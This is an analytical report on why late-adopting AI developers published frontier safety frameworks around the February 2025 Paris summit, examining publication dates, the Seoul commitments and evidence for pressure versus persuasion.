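# What publication dates reveal about why late-adopting AI developers published frontier safety frameworks

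## The frameworks, the Seoul pledge and the record of dates

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it will assess its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen organisations at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. By March 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, and at least four of them had first done so in the eight days up to and including the opening of the Paris summit. This timing raises the question of whether these companies had come to believe in frameworks or published because missing the deadline would have exposed them.

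### What a framework contains

The frameworks address extreme risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Anthropic set a similar threshold. The frameworks mostly don't cover bias, misinformation and other everyday complaints about chatbots, which developers handle under separate policies.

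Most frameworks set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, for example, graded models low, medium, high or critical in four areas, one of which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached "high" in that area if, among other things, it could help anyone with basic training in a relevant field (such as an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create such a threat. OpenAI promised to score each model with and without its safeguards, and to deploy only models that scored "medium" or below with them. A model that scored "high" without safeguards therefore needed protections that lowered its score before release, and OpenAI also had to tighten its security against theft of the model.

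METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes the standard comparison of these documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks it covers include safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates, but they otherwise differ a good deal. All except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's have capability thresholds. Cohere, which sells to businesses, wrote mainly about malware, discriminatory outputs and similar harms to its customers.

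The word "framework" thus covers documents of quite different ambition, and the count depends on which ones are included. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four published frameworks in September 2024 and left out Naver's, which had been public since June. METR's list of twelve is now the usual set.

METR, then called ARC Evals, also worked out the general scheme that the first framework drew on. When Anthropic (2023) announced that framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and thanked it for advice. METR belongs to the safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits and funders who work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI. If the later developers were persuaded by argument to publish frameworks, the arguments probably came from this community.

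### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) (the Seoul commitments), in which AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Ten of the sixteen original signatories now have a framework on METR's list: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Naver and G42. The other six were Mistral AI, IBM, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. G42 is based in Abu Dhabi and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company among the sixteen.

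The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the upcoming summit in France. They had 265 days from the announcement to the opening of the Paris summit.

The pledge set out the signatories' commitments in eight numbered paragraphs. Signatories would assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also promised to assign staff and resources to this work and to report on it publicly, except where doing so would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

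A company that followed these paragraphs closely would end up with a document much like those Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. The pledge in effect promoted an idea that METR and Anthropic had begun circulating the year before. This makes it harder to separate the safety community's influence from that of the summits.

The commitments were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty and appoints nobody to decide whether a company has complied. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the pledge but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit*. There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep such pledges. Four large developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three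 of the four had not yet given that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

A company that missed the Paris deadline therefore risked little more than embarrassment, at least until later laws required publication. METR put up a public list of companies with frameworks on 8 February 2025, two days before the summit. Speakers at the summit described the results of voluntary pledges on AI reporting as patchy and said that legislation could be needed (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). On 19 February The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, announced that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them in a press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies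 Fell Short*, 2025). Meta and xAI had both published something by then, so publishing a document was not enough to avoid criticism.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, the UK government added four signatories, which MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified as NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. That brought the total to twenty, eight of which have never published a framework that METR counts. Magic, a Californian company building AI that writes code, had published its framework in July 2024, about seven months before it signed, so the pledge did not yet apply to it.

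### The record of dates

Three of the twelve developers first published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, although researchers often describe all twelve as having published "following" it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) does so, as does *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers change their frameworks. Anyone reasoning about what caused developers to publish therefore needs the exact dates.

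The companies themselves dated the earliest documents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks each carry a date, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's on 17 May 2024. Naver first published its framework on 17 June (NAVER, 2024), though some readers may have seen an August date because the company posted an English web version on 7 August. Alaga and colleagues date Magic's framework to July 2024, and Zhu dates it to 2 July.

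The February 2025 dates need more care. Despite its title, Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* contains a March 2026 copy of METR's list, which dates Meta's framework to 3 February and Microsoft's to 8 February. Zhu dates G42's framework to 6 February, and a string of digits in the file's URL appears to be a timestamp for the same day.

The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to an xAI draft dated 20 February, ten days after the summit opened. Zhu has an earlier draft, labelled 10 February, and found only one material change between the two. This report uses the earlier date.

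Three developers' frameworks are hard to date precisely. The file METR linked to for Amazon has a name ending in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that a draft of 7 February was finished on the 9th. This is better evidence of when Amazon finished writing than of when it published. Cohere's file name gives only February 2025. NVIDIA's framework was on METR's list by March 2025, but no firmer evidence shows whether it was published before or after the summit.

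| Developer | Framework | First published | Days before the Paris summit opened | Precision of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 510 | Day |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 420 | Day |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 269 | Day |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 17 June 2024 | 238 | Day |
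| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2 July 2024 | 223 | Day, from an outside researcher |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | 7 | Day, from METR's list |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | 4 | Day, from an outside researcher |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 8 February 2025 | 2 | Day, from METR's list |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | 10 February 2025 | 0 | Day, from an outside researcher |
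| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Not fixed | Month only; file name suggests the 9th or later |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Not fixed | Month only |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Not fixed | Latest possible month only |

Nine of the twelve are late adopters, meaning they first published after governments announced the Seoul commitments. Naver and Magic published within six weeks of the announcement. Among developers with a firm date, nobody else published a first framework for 216 days, until Meta did so a week before the summit. G42, Microsoft and xAI followed within seven days of Meta. Amazon probably did too, and Cohere may have. All six developers that certainly published in February 2025 were original signatories. Only NVIDIA may have published its first framework during the 216-day gap, and it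 had not signed the pledge for most of that time.

The set has stayed at twelve since. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had the same twelve names at the end of 2025, and Zhu was still working with twelve in September 2026. This is decent evidence that first publications have stopped, but not proof, because a collection that takes the Seoul summit as its starting point could miss a newcomer that published only to satisfy the law.

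### Pressed or convinced

Persuasion, coercive pressure or a mix of the two could explain why a late adopter published a framework. Persuasion means that the people who ran the company came to believe a framework was worth having, perhaps through contact with safety researchers or through staff they had hired. Coercive pressure means that outsiders penalize a company for not publishing, with anything from bad press over a broken promise to a fine. In a mixed case, a company's safety staff may have wanted a framework for a year and got their executives' attention only when the deadline came near.

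Why the companies published their frameworks matters first for deciding which efforts deserve credit. Nonprofits and their funders have worked for years on dangerous-capabilities research, model policies and advice to companies. If that work convinced Amazon or Microsoft, there is reason to do more of it. If the companies published because two governments had obtained a promise with a deadline, and critics were ready to check it, then money and effort might do more good in securing more such promises, or laws.

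A company's reason for publishing also affects what to expect next. A company that published under pressure has an obvious reason to neglect its framework when the pressure lifts, or to settle from the start for symbolic adoption, publishing a document that formally meets the demand but changes little in practice. Current frameworks leave plenty of room for this. Stelling and colleagues estimated that a developer that adopted every leading practice now in use among its peers would score only 54% on their scale, triple the current median.

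A framework that a developer adopts out of conviction may not last either. Zhu traced 306 material changes to developers' existing commitments, and in 230 of them the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Anthropic did so in 47 of 57 such changes in its first major revision, although it had no summit deadline to meet when it first published. Whether commitments last is therefore an unreliable guide to why a developer made them, which is one reason to look at publication dates.

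Even if late adopters published their frameworks under pressure, safety advocates may have contributed by persuading the governments that pressed them. The Seoul commitments included thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping, much like those METR had asked companies to adopt. When the governments announced the commitments, Computer Weekly quoted several outside experts, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who stressed the need for international agreement on "red lines".

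## What a publication date can and cannot show about cause

A date is evidence about cause only if rival explanations predict different dates. At least five explanations could account for when the late adopters published, and more than one of them predicts a burst of frameworks in early February 2025. Choosing between them requires comparing how likely each makes that burst, and what each predicts about a framework's content and the company's conduct after the summit.

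### Five explanations

The pledge deadline is the most obvious possible cause. Sixteen organisations had promised to publish before Paris, and critics could easily name any that did not. This pressure affected whether organisations published a document more than what they put in it. When the governments announced the pledge, Stein-Perlman (2024) complained in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* that people discussed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to what the plans said, and might not notice if one was meaningless.

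Persuasion could have come through new staff or through contact with safety researchers. Such contact was available to developers. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk given while the Paris frameworks were still coming out, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), said that METR directly advises many companies on writing frameworks. METR also posts example drafts and invites developers to get in touch. Hires are harder to interpret. Stein-Perlman observed in May 2024 that most of the signatories had no staff doing work such as evaluating dangerous capabilities, while Painter has seen frameworks prompt companies to hire for safety and security. A safety hire may therefore be a result of a framework rather than its cause, and only the order of events can show which.

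Companies may also have copied one another. Painter said their security teams were experts in their own field and mainly wanted to know what other companies were committing to. Companies could draw on published summaries of existing frameworks. METR set out the shared elements of the first three, with excerpts, in August 2024. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, described the usual components in its *Issue Brief* when only a handful of firms had published frameworks.

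A fourth possibility is that a developer was about to release a model powerful enough to need a framework. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (January 2025) pointed out that some capabilities were becoming cheaper to produce, which increased the number of frontier developers. But this cannot explain every case, because some signatories probably had no such model. METR's example drafts include one for "pre-frontier" AI.

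Companies may also have published frameworks to prepare for a law they expected. The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024. In Britain, Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy. Labour had still not legislated when they wrote, a year later. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggests that governments might incorporate frameworks into regulation.

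The five explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | Dates | Content | Conduct after the Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge deadline | Just before 10 February 2025, whatever else the company is doing | Follows the Seoul paragraphs and adds little | Few updates; the company lets later dates slip |
| Persuasion through hires or contact | Some months after a hire or the start of advice, so different for each company | Resembles the advisers' drafts and goes beyond the pledge | The company applies the framework to new models and revises it unprompted |
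| Imitation of rivals | Soon after rivals publish, whenever that is | Borrows rivals' structure and wording | Revisions follow rivals' revisions, including weaker ones |
| A new model | Shortly before a major release | Thresholds and tests suit that model | The company reports test results when it releases the model |
| Anticipation of law | Ahead of votes and legal deadlines | Tracks draft legal requirements | Revisions come as the legal text settles |

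Most of these explanations fit a theory from 1983, in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike under three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as governments, and here includes the pledge deadline and the expected laws. Mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to imitate others. Normative pressure comes through shared training and professional networks, and here includes hires and contact with safety researchers. The need to cover a new model is an internal reason, so it falls outside the theory. DiMaggio and Powell did not think the three pressures could always be separated in practice, and a company in late 2024 could easily have felt all of them.

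### Hoop tests and smoking guns

To explain a single event, political scientists often use process tracing, in which they look for evidence that helps distinguish rival explanations. Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test that such evidence can provide, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) gives a widely used account of them.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass, so failing it rules an explanation out, but passing it does not prove the explanation true. For example, if a company published because of its Seoul promise, it must have made the promise first. Magic published about seven months before it signed, so its own promise cannot be the reason. Likewise, if a new safety hire persuaded a company to write a framework, the company must have hired that person before it decided to write one.

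Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does little harm, since a guilty person may have put the gun away. An internal instruction to publish a framework before the summit, whatever state it was in, would be a smoking gun for the pledge-deadline explanation. For the persuasion explanation, the smoking gun might be a draft that the company was already using to make decisions before any government asked for a pledge.

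Collier's other two tests are the weakest and the strongest. A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest, but a single piece of evidence rarely does both.

A date in the last week before Paris passes a hoop test for the pledge-deadline explanation, since a company that cares only about the deadline has little reason to publish months early. To be smoking-gun evidence, the date would also have to be very unlikely under the other explanations. Collier warns that classifying evidence this way depends on the investigator's assumptions, and the important one here is how a company convinced of a framework's value behaves when it has a deadline.

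In a 2019 addendum, Collier also accepted a correction from the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who showed that rival explanations need not exclude one another. If both causes contributed, as when convinced staff needed a deadline to get their executives' attention, it makes little sense to ask which was the real one. One can still ask whether and when the framework would have appeared without the deadline.

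### How unlikely the cluster is

To measure how unusual the February cluster is, suppose the pledge had no effect on timing and each of the nine late adopters was equally likely to publish on any of the 265 days between the Seoul announcement and the opening of the Paris summit. The eight days from 3 to 10 February make up 3.0% of that period, so the expected number of companies publishing in that window is about 0.27. At least four companies did: Meta, G42, Microsoft and xAI.

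If the companies chose their dates independently, the chance of four or more of the nine falling in the window is a binomial sum, where p = 8/265:

P(4 or more) = Σ (from k = 4 to 9) of C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k) ≈ 0.00009

That is about 1 in 11,000. Amazon probably published in the same window, and counting it lowers the figure to roughly 1 in 350,000. The calculation assumes that Cohere and NVIDIA published at some other time before the summit, so it may understate how striking the cluster was.

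The window starts on 3 February because Meta published that day, and choosing a window to fit the dates makes the clustering look less likely to be chance than it is. The last 31 days before the summit, a window chosen without looking at the dates, give a fairer test. They make up 11.7% of the period, so if publication were spread evenly, the chance of four or more companies publishing in them would be about 1.5%. An even spread is still a poor description of what happened, but the evidence against it is weaker than with the earlier figure of 1 in 11,000.

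The bigger problem is that the binomial formula assumes each company chose its date independently. The late adopters watched the same rivals, could consult the same advisers and in most cases had signed the same pledge. If Meta's publication on 3 February prompted G42, Microsoft and xAI to release documents they had already prepared, then only Meta's date needs explaining, and the chance of one company publishing in an eight-day window is 3%. The number of independent decisions is somewhere between one and four, but the dates alone are not enough to determine it.

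Even a perfect calculation would only rule out an even spread of dates, which none of the five explanations predicts. Imitation alone produces clusters, in February or at any other time, and a legal deadline or a busy season for model releases would too. The tiny probability shows that something coordinated the dates, and the summit is by far the most likely candidate because the cluster ends when the promise fell due. But the summit could have determined when developers published their frameworks without being the reason the frameworks exist.

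### How far the cluster should move an open mind

Bennett (2014) noted in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that the four tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. Under this logic, evidence supports an explanation to the extent that the explanation makes the evidence more probable than a rival explanation does. An example with invented but reasonable numbers illustrates how little the February dates alone can show about cause.

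Take one company, and start with even odds that it published under pressure or out of conviction. Suppose that a company under pressure has a 0.9 chance of publishing in the final eight days. A convinced company has other work to do and puts things off like anyone else, so give it a chance of 0.7. The probability that a company which published in those days was under pressure is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56%

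which is hardly different from the 50% at the start.

Suppose instead that convinced companies ignore deadlines. Their chance of publishing in the window falls to 3%, the same as if dates were spread evenly, and the probability of pressure rises to 97%. The clustering argument therefore depends almost entirely on how likely a convinced company is to publish in the window. People who see the February dates as strong evidence of pressure are assuming, perhaps without noticing, that a convinced company would have published at some other time.

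Multiplying the evidence across the four companies gives a higher figure, 73%. This calculation is valid only if all four had the same motive and set their dates independently, and neither is likely.

Conduct after the deadline helps more. Suppose that a company under pressure has a 0.6 chance of neglecting its framework once the summit is over, for instance by missing a date that it set itself, as xAI later did. Suppose that a convinced company has a 0.2 chance. The two ratios multiply, and the results look like this:

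| What the company did | Chance under pressure | Chance under persuasion | Probability of pressure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in the final eight days | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Then neglected the framework | 0.6 | 0.2 | 79% |
| Or instead kept it up | 0.4 | 0.8 | 39% |

If a developer neglects its framework after publishing it, the estimated probability that it published under pressure rises more than three times as much as it did from the publication date. If the developer maintains the framework, the estimate falls below its starting value. Both observations are useful because a developer that published under pressure is more likely to neglect its framework than one that was persuaded to adopt it.

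These numbers are also uncertain, because multiplying the ratios assumes that a convinced company that published at the last minute is no more likely than other convinced companies to neglect its framework. A convinced but disorganised company might publish its framework late and neglect it afterwards. If such a company's chance of neglect is 0.4 rather than 0.2, the 79% falls to 66%. Upkeep is also weaker evidence once a law requires it, so the most informative conduct falls between February 2025 and when each company came under a legal duty.

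### Four dates, only one of them public

At least three events came before each publication: the company decided to sign the pledge, decided to write a framework, and finished writing it. The explanations apply to different events, and much of the confusion about pressure and persuasion comes from using the publication date as a proxy for the earlier events.

The original sixteen companies had to sign by 21 May 2024, so their signing dates are nearly identical and cannot be used to tell them apart. A company might have signed because its leaders liked the idea, because two governments asked, or because refusing would have looked bad when its rivals were signing. It may also have given little thought to a promise that required nothing of it for nine months.

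The date a company decided to write its framework bears most directly on whether it was persuaded, but outsiders seldom know that date. If an executive became convinced in June 2024, the company could have largely finished the framework by autumn and still published it in February 2025. A company that started in January 2025 because its lawyers had found the promise on a list would have the same publication date.

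The date a company finished its framework is better evidence of how much it cared about the deadline than the publication date is. Amazon's file name suggests that work continued until the day before the summit. This is evidence of a rush, although a company that believes in a document may also argue over its wording until the last minute. If a company finished its framework weeks before publishing it, that would suggest it was waiting for an occasion or for rivals to publish first.

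Some of the delay may reflect the work needed to prepare for a framework's commitments. Painter said one small company thought it might have to take its whole team of 30 off research to meet the proposed security standards. A start-up in that position could accept every argument for a framework and still take most of a year to publish one it could honour. Large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft have less of an excuse, since they have large, experienced security departments.

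For some companies, there is evidence of when work on a framework began, including named advisers, early drafts, job advertisements and remarks by staff. One such record is more useful for establishing cause than a more precise clustering calculation. If work began before May 2024, for example, the pledge made that month cannot be why the company started its framework, though it may well be why the company finished it.

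### Convinced organisations also work to deadlines

Organisations that plainly believed in frameworks have also published around summits, so we can partly check the assumption that a convinced company might well publish in the last week before one.

In September 2023 the British Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta did so on 27 October, five days before the summit opened, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023). Most of these documents were not frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic already had a framework and OpenAI was two months away from publishing one, yet both published their policies on the same day as three companies that would not have a framework for another fifteen months.

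Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Google had just released a new version when Painter spoke, around the time of the Paris summit. Safety researchers also publish around the summits. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025, and the UK Government presented it as a source for the discussions in Paris. The UK AI Safety Institute's guide to writing frameworks is dated 5 February, within the same eight days as the frameworks from Meta, G42, Microsoft and xAI, although the institute did not need to be persuaded to take frameworks seriously.

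These cases make it hard to argue that a convinced organisation would ignore a summit, and they rule out the 97% reading, but they do not establish that 0.7 is right. Of the five developers that published before 2025, only Google DeepMind did so in the eight days before a summit. Using that one-in-five rate for convinced companies would raise the probability of pressure to 82%. But this comparison is biased because the five are early by definition, which excludes any convinced company that procrastinated.

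The 2023 episode is also some evidence against persuasion. On the day that the six companies published their policies, the British government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which explained risk thresholds, safeguards tied to them and preparations to pause. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had answered the request that this paper accompanied, so they almost certainly knew of the idea after October 2023. None of them published a framework until February 2025. If persuasion is the explanation, it must have been slow or come from something other than learning that frameworks existed. The simplest explanation is that by then the companies had a promise to keep, although an outsider could see the same publication dates if the companies had been working privately during those fifteen months.

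### Who shaped the Seoul text

There is decent evidence that safety researchers' ideas reached the pledge through governments, so persuasion played a part before companies came under pressure. Painter dates METR's original scheme to early 2023 and credits advice from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and others. The British government's October 2023 paper adopted much of this approach under the name "responsible capability scaling". The government wrote it after working with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society. The paper's main steps, from risk assessment to preparations to pause, reappear in the same order in the first four paragraphs of the Seoul commitments.

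Ritchie and colleagues say in their history that the Seoul pledge drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ritchie and Anderljung work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that later helped the British government run a conference on frameworks. They are well placed to know what influenced the pledge, but they also belong to the community whose influence is in question. Stein-Perlman, who was more critical of the existing frameworks, read the pledge the same way when it came out, as basically a promise by the companies to write responsible scaling policies.

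The early adopters also helped create the summits. Ritchie and colleagues report that the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI. Sunak announced one the next month. He also put Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, in charge of the government's AI taskforce, which later became the AI Safety Institute. People worried about severe risks had influence inside the British government well before the Seoul summit.

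Other businesses had access too. A week before the Seoul meeting, the trade body techUK hosted the Technology Secretary and more than 50 business representatives to discuss what they wanted from the summit. The documents clearly resemble each other, and each could plausibly have influenced the next, but none of these accounts identifies who drafted the pledge or who asked for the deadline.

Even if the ideas did spread this way, Meta's executives would still have published its framework to keep a promise, so knowing how the ideas spread helps little in predicting what Meta will do next.

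A late framework's resemblance to METR's drafts is also weak evidence that METR or someone like it advised the company, because any signatory could have taken the same ideas, including thresholds, safeguards and halting conditions, from the Seoul pledge. Only features that the pledge lacks can point to some other influence. One candidate is a threshold for AI that automates AI research, a danger that Painter considers central and that the pledge never mentions. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Amazon, Microsoft and Magic cover it, while Meta and G42 do not. This shows that Amazon and Microsoft looked beyond the pledge, but not that they talked to a safety researcher, since they could have taken the threshold from Anthropic's framework.

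### Help and pressure from the same government

The British government, which had obtained the promise with South Korea, also helped companies to keep it. On 19 September 2024, its press release *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) announced a conference and restated the promise and its deadline. Peter Kyle, by then Technology Secretary, said the discussions would give companies "a clear focus" on where to strengthen their plans.

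The AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI held the conference near San Francisco on 21 and 22 November, with places for about 100 invited people. Under the institute's call for contributions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), signatories could present current or draft frameworks, or parts of them, and receive comments from researchers and other companies. The institute also asked what companies without a framework were struggling with and what resources they would find useful.

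The institute's guide, *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025), followed in February. It summarised what companies, governments and researchers thought a good framework should contain, organised around identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governing the process inside the company. The guide opens with the Seoul promise and is presented as an overview of work so far and a starting point for discussion. It contains no threat, and it would have been useful both to a company that wanted to write a good framework and to one that wanted to do as little as it could.

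Buhl and colleagues submitted the guide late on 5 February, two days after Meta published its framework and one day before G42 did. The guide cannot have shaped Meta's framework, and it could barely have affected the others unless the companies saw a draft or heard the same advice in November. The conference is a more likely influence because it left companies more than ten weeks for revisions.

Sending staff to the San Francisco event is weak evidence that persuasion, rather than pressure, led a company to publish a framework. Those staff had contact with safety researchers before the company published, but the event existed because the companies had a deadline, and its organisers included the government that had set it. The contact may have improved the framework, or even convinced someone that it was worth having, without being an independent reason for writing one. Contact before May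 2024 is much better evidence for persuasion, as is advice a company sought on matters the pledge did not cover.

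## Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic: publishing before the deadline

Five developers published their first frameworks at least seven months before the Paris summit, so its deadline can't explain their timing. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had staff or outside partners working on severe risks, which makes them a useful comparison group. If such companies also tended to publish just before summits, a publication date in early February 2025 is poor evidence that a late adopter acted under pressure.

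| Document | Date | Nearest summit | Distance from its opening day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first framework | 19 September 2023 | Bletchley, 1 November 2023 | 43 days before |
| OpenAI, first framework | 18 December 2023 | Bletchley | 47 days after |
| Google DeepMind, first framework | 17 May 2024 | Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 4 days before |
| Naver, first framework | 17 June 2024 | Seoul | 27 days after |
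| Magic, first framework | 2 July 2024 | Seoul | 42 days after |
| Google DeepMind, second version | 4 February 2025 | Paris, 10 February 2025 | 6 days before |

All five companies published their first frameworks within seven weeks of a summit, but only Google DeepMind did so in the month before one. The 30-day periods before the three summits opened make up 17% of the time from September 2023 to the Paris summit, so if publication dates were spread evenly, about one of the five would fall in those periods by chance. Unlike the late adopters, the early publishers as a group did not cluster just before summits. The case against inferring coercion from a pre-summit date rests mostly on Google DeepMind, which twice published just before a summit.

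### Anthropic and OpenAI around Bletchley

The British government asked companies for their safety policies in September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its framework. Anthropic's reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, does not make clear whether the two were connected. In it, the company welcomed the government's support for such policies, agreed that they were key to managing the risks of more capable AI, and then wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its own. "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's own belief that such policies were key. The second reading is more likely, because METR had been working on the underlying scheme since early that year and Anthropic could hardly have written its policy in the days or weeks after the request.

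Anthropic (2023) credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals in the policy itself, and also acknowledged emerging government policy. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, the company's chief executive traced the policy to the difficulty of measuring risk in a fast-moving field, with the computing power available for AI growing eightfold a year. He gave that explanation after publication, to a government audience. The credit to ARC Evals is the best evidence of persuasion for any of the five developers, because it dates from publication and names people who had worked on the idea.

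OpenAI's framework began as a summit announcement. In a reply to the British government on 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, OpenAI (2023) said it was developing a policy covering cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomous AI. It also announced a new team, led by Aleksander Madry, to write and maintain the policy. *Frontier risk and preparedness* presented this work alongside OpenAI's contributions to the summit. OpenAI published the finished framework 53 days after the reply.

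Safety researchers had been in contact with OpenAI well before then. The Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to copy themselves and gather resources, and OpenAI cited those tests in its reply. This contact came before both the summit and the framework, so the timing is consistent with researchers having persuaded OpenAI to publish one. But testing a model differs from advising on policy, and OpenAI did not say that the testers had suggested a framework.

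A leadership dispute at OpenAI is a rival explanation for the December date. In November, the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Inquirer's *OpenAI unveils AI risk assessment guidelines* discussed the framework alongside reports that board members had criticised Altman for favouring faster development over questions about risk. The dispute gave OpenAI good reason to show that it took safety seriously. But OpenAI had promised the policy in October, so the dispute can explain the framework's timing or emphasis, not the decision to write one.

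### What the Bletchley request produced

The UK Government lists a policy from Inflection as well as those from the six companies whose replies came out together on 27 October. The government had asked about nine areas, including security, vulnerability reporting and the labelling of AI-generated material. The first area, "responsible capability scaling", was in effect a question about frontier safety frameworks.

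Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the wording of that question. The government asked for "any draft or enacted policy documents" describing how a company managed increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which it would consider it unsafe to continue. The Seoul signatories later promised to publish something similar. But the government was asking companies for policies they already had, and a company without one could describe something else.

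Amazon did so, replying that measuring the capabilities of advanced models was an evolving science and that its own Titan models added no safety risk beyond that of internet access alone. For later models, it listed problems for researchers to solve first, such as agreeing on what a "capability" is. It gave no capability thresholds or conditions for stopping.

Meta (2023) pointed to the voluntary commitments it had made at the White House in July and to the documents it had released with Llama 2, its openly available language model. It reported testing Llama 2 for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and called the findings marginal. It gave no policy for future models, but said it looked forward to exploring what adaptations the field might need to handle more dangerous ones.

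Microsoft came closest. Fifteen months before it had a framework, it already had part of the practice that a framework describes. It had run a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI since 2021, and the two companies had agreed capability thresholds that triggered a review before release. Microsoft said it had set up this process well ahead of any regulation or outside commitment. But it did not publish the thresholds, and on the wider question of how to develop more capable models it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy. OpenAI said in its own reply that the board dealt with releasing models, not with earlier decisions about whether to train them.

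Outside reviewers reached much the same view. Fifteen people compared the replies with 42 government-recommended practices for *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. They found that only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling, and marked down Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft for lacking one. Anthropic scored highest overall with 82%, while Amazon got 58% and Meta 48%.

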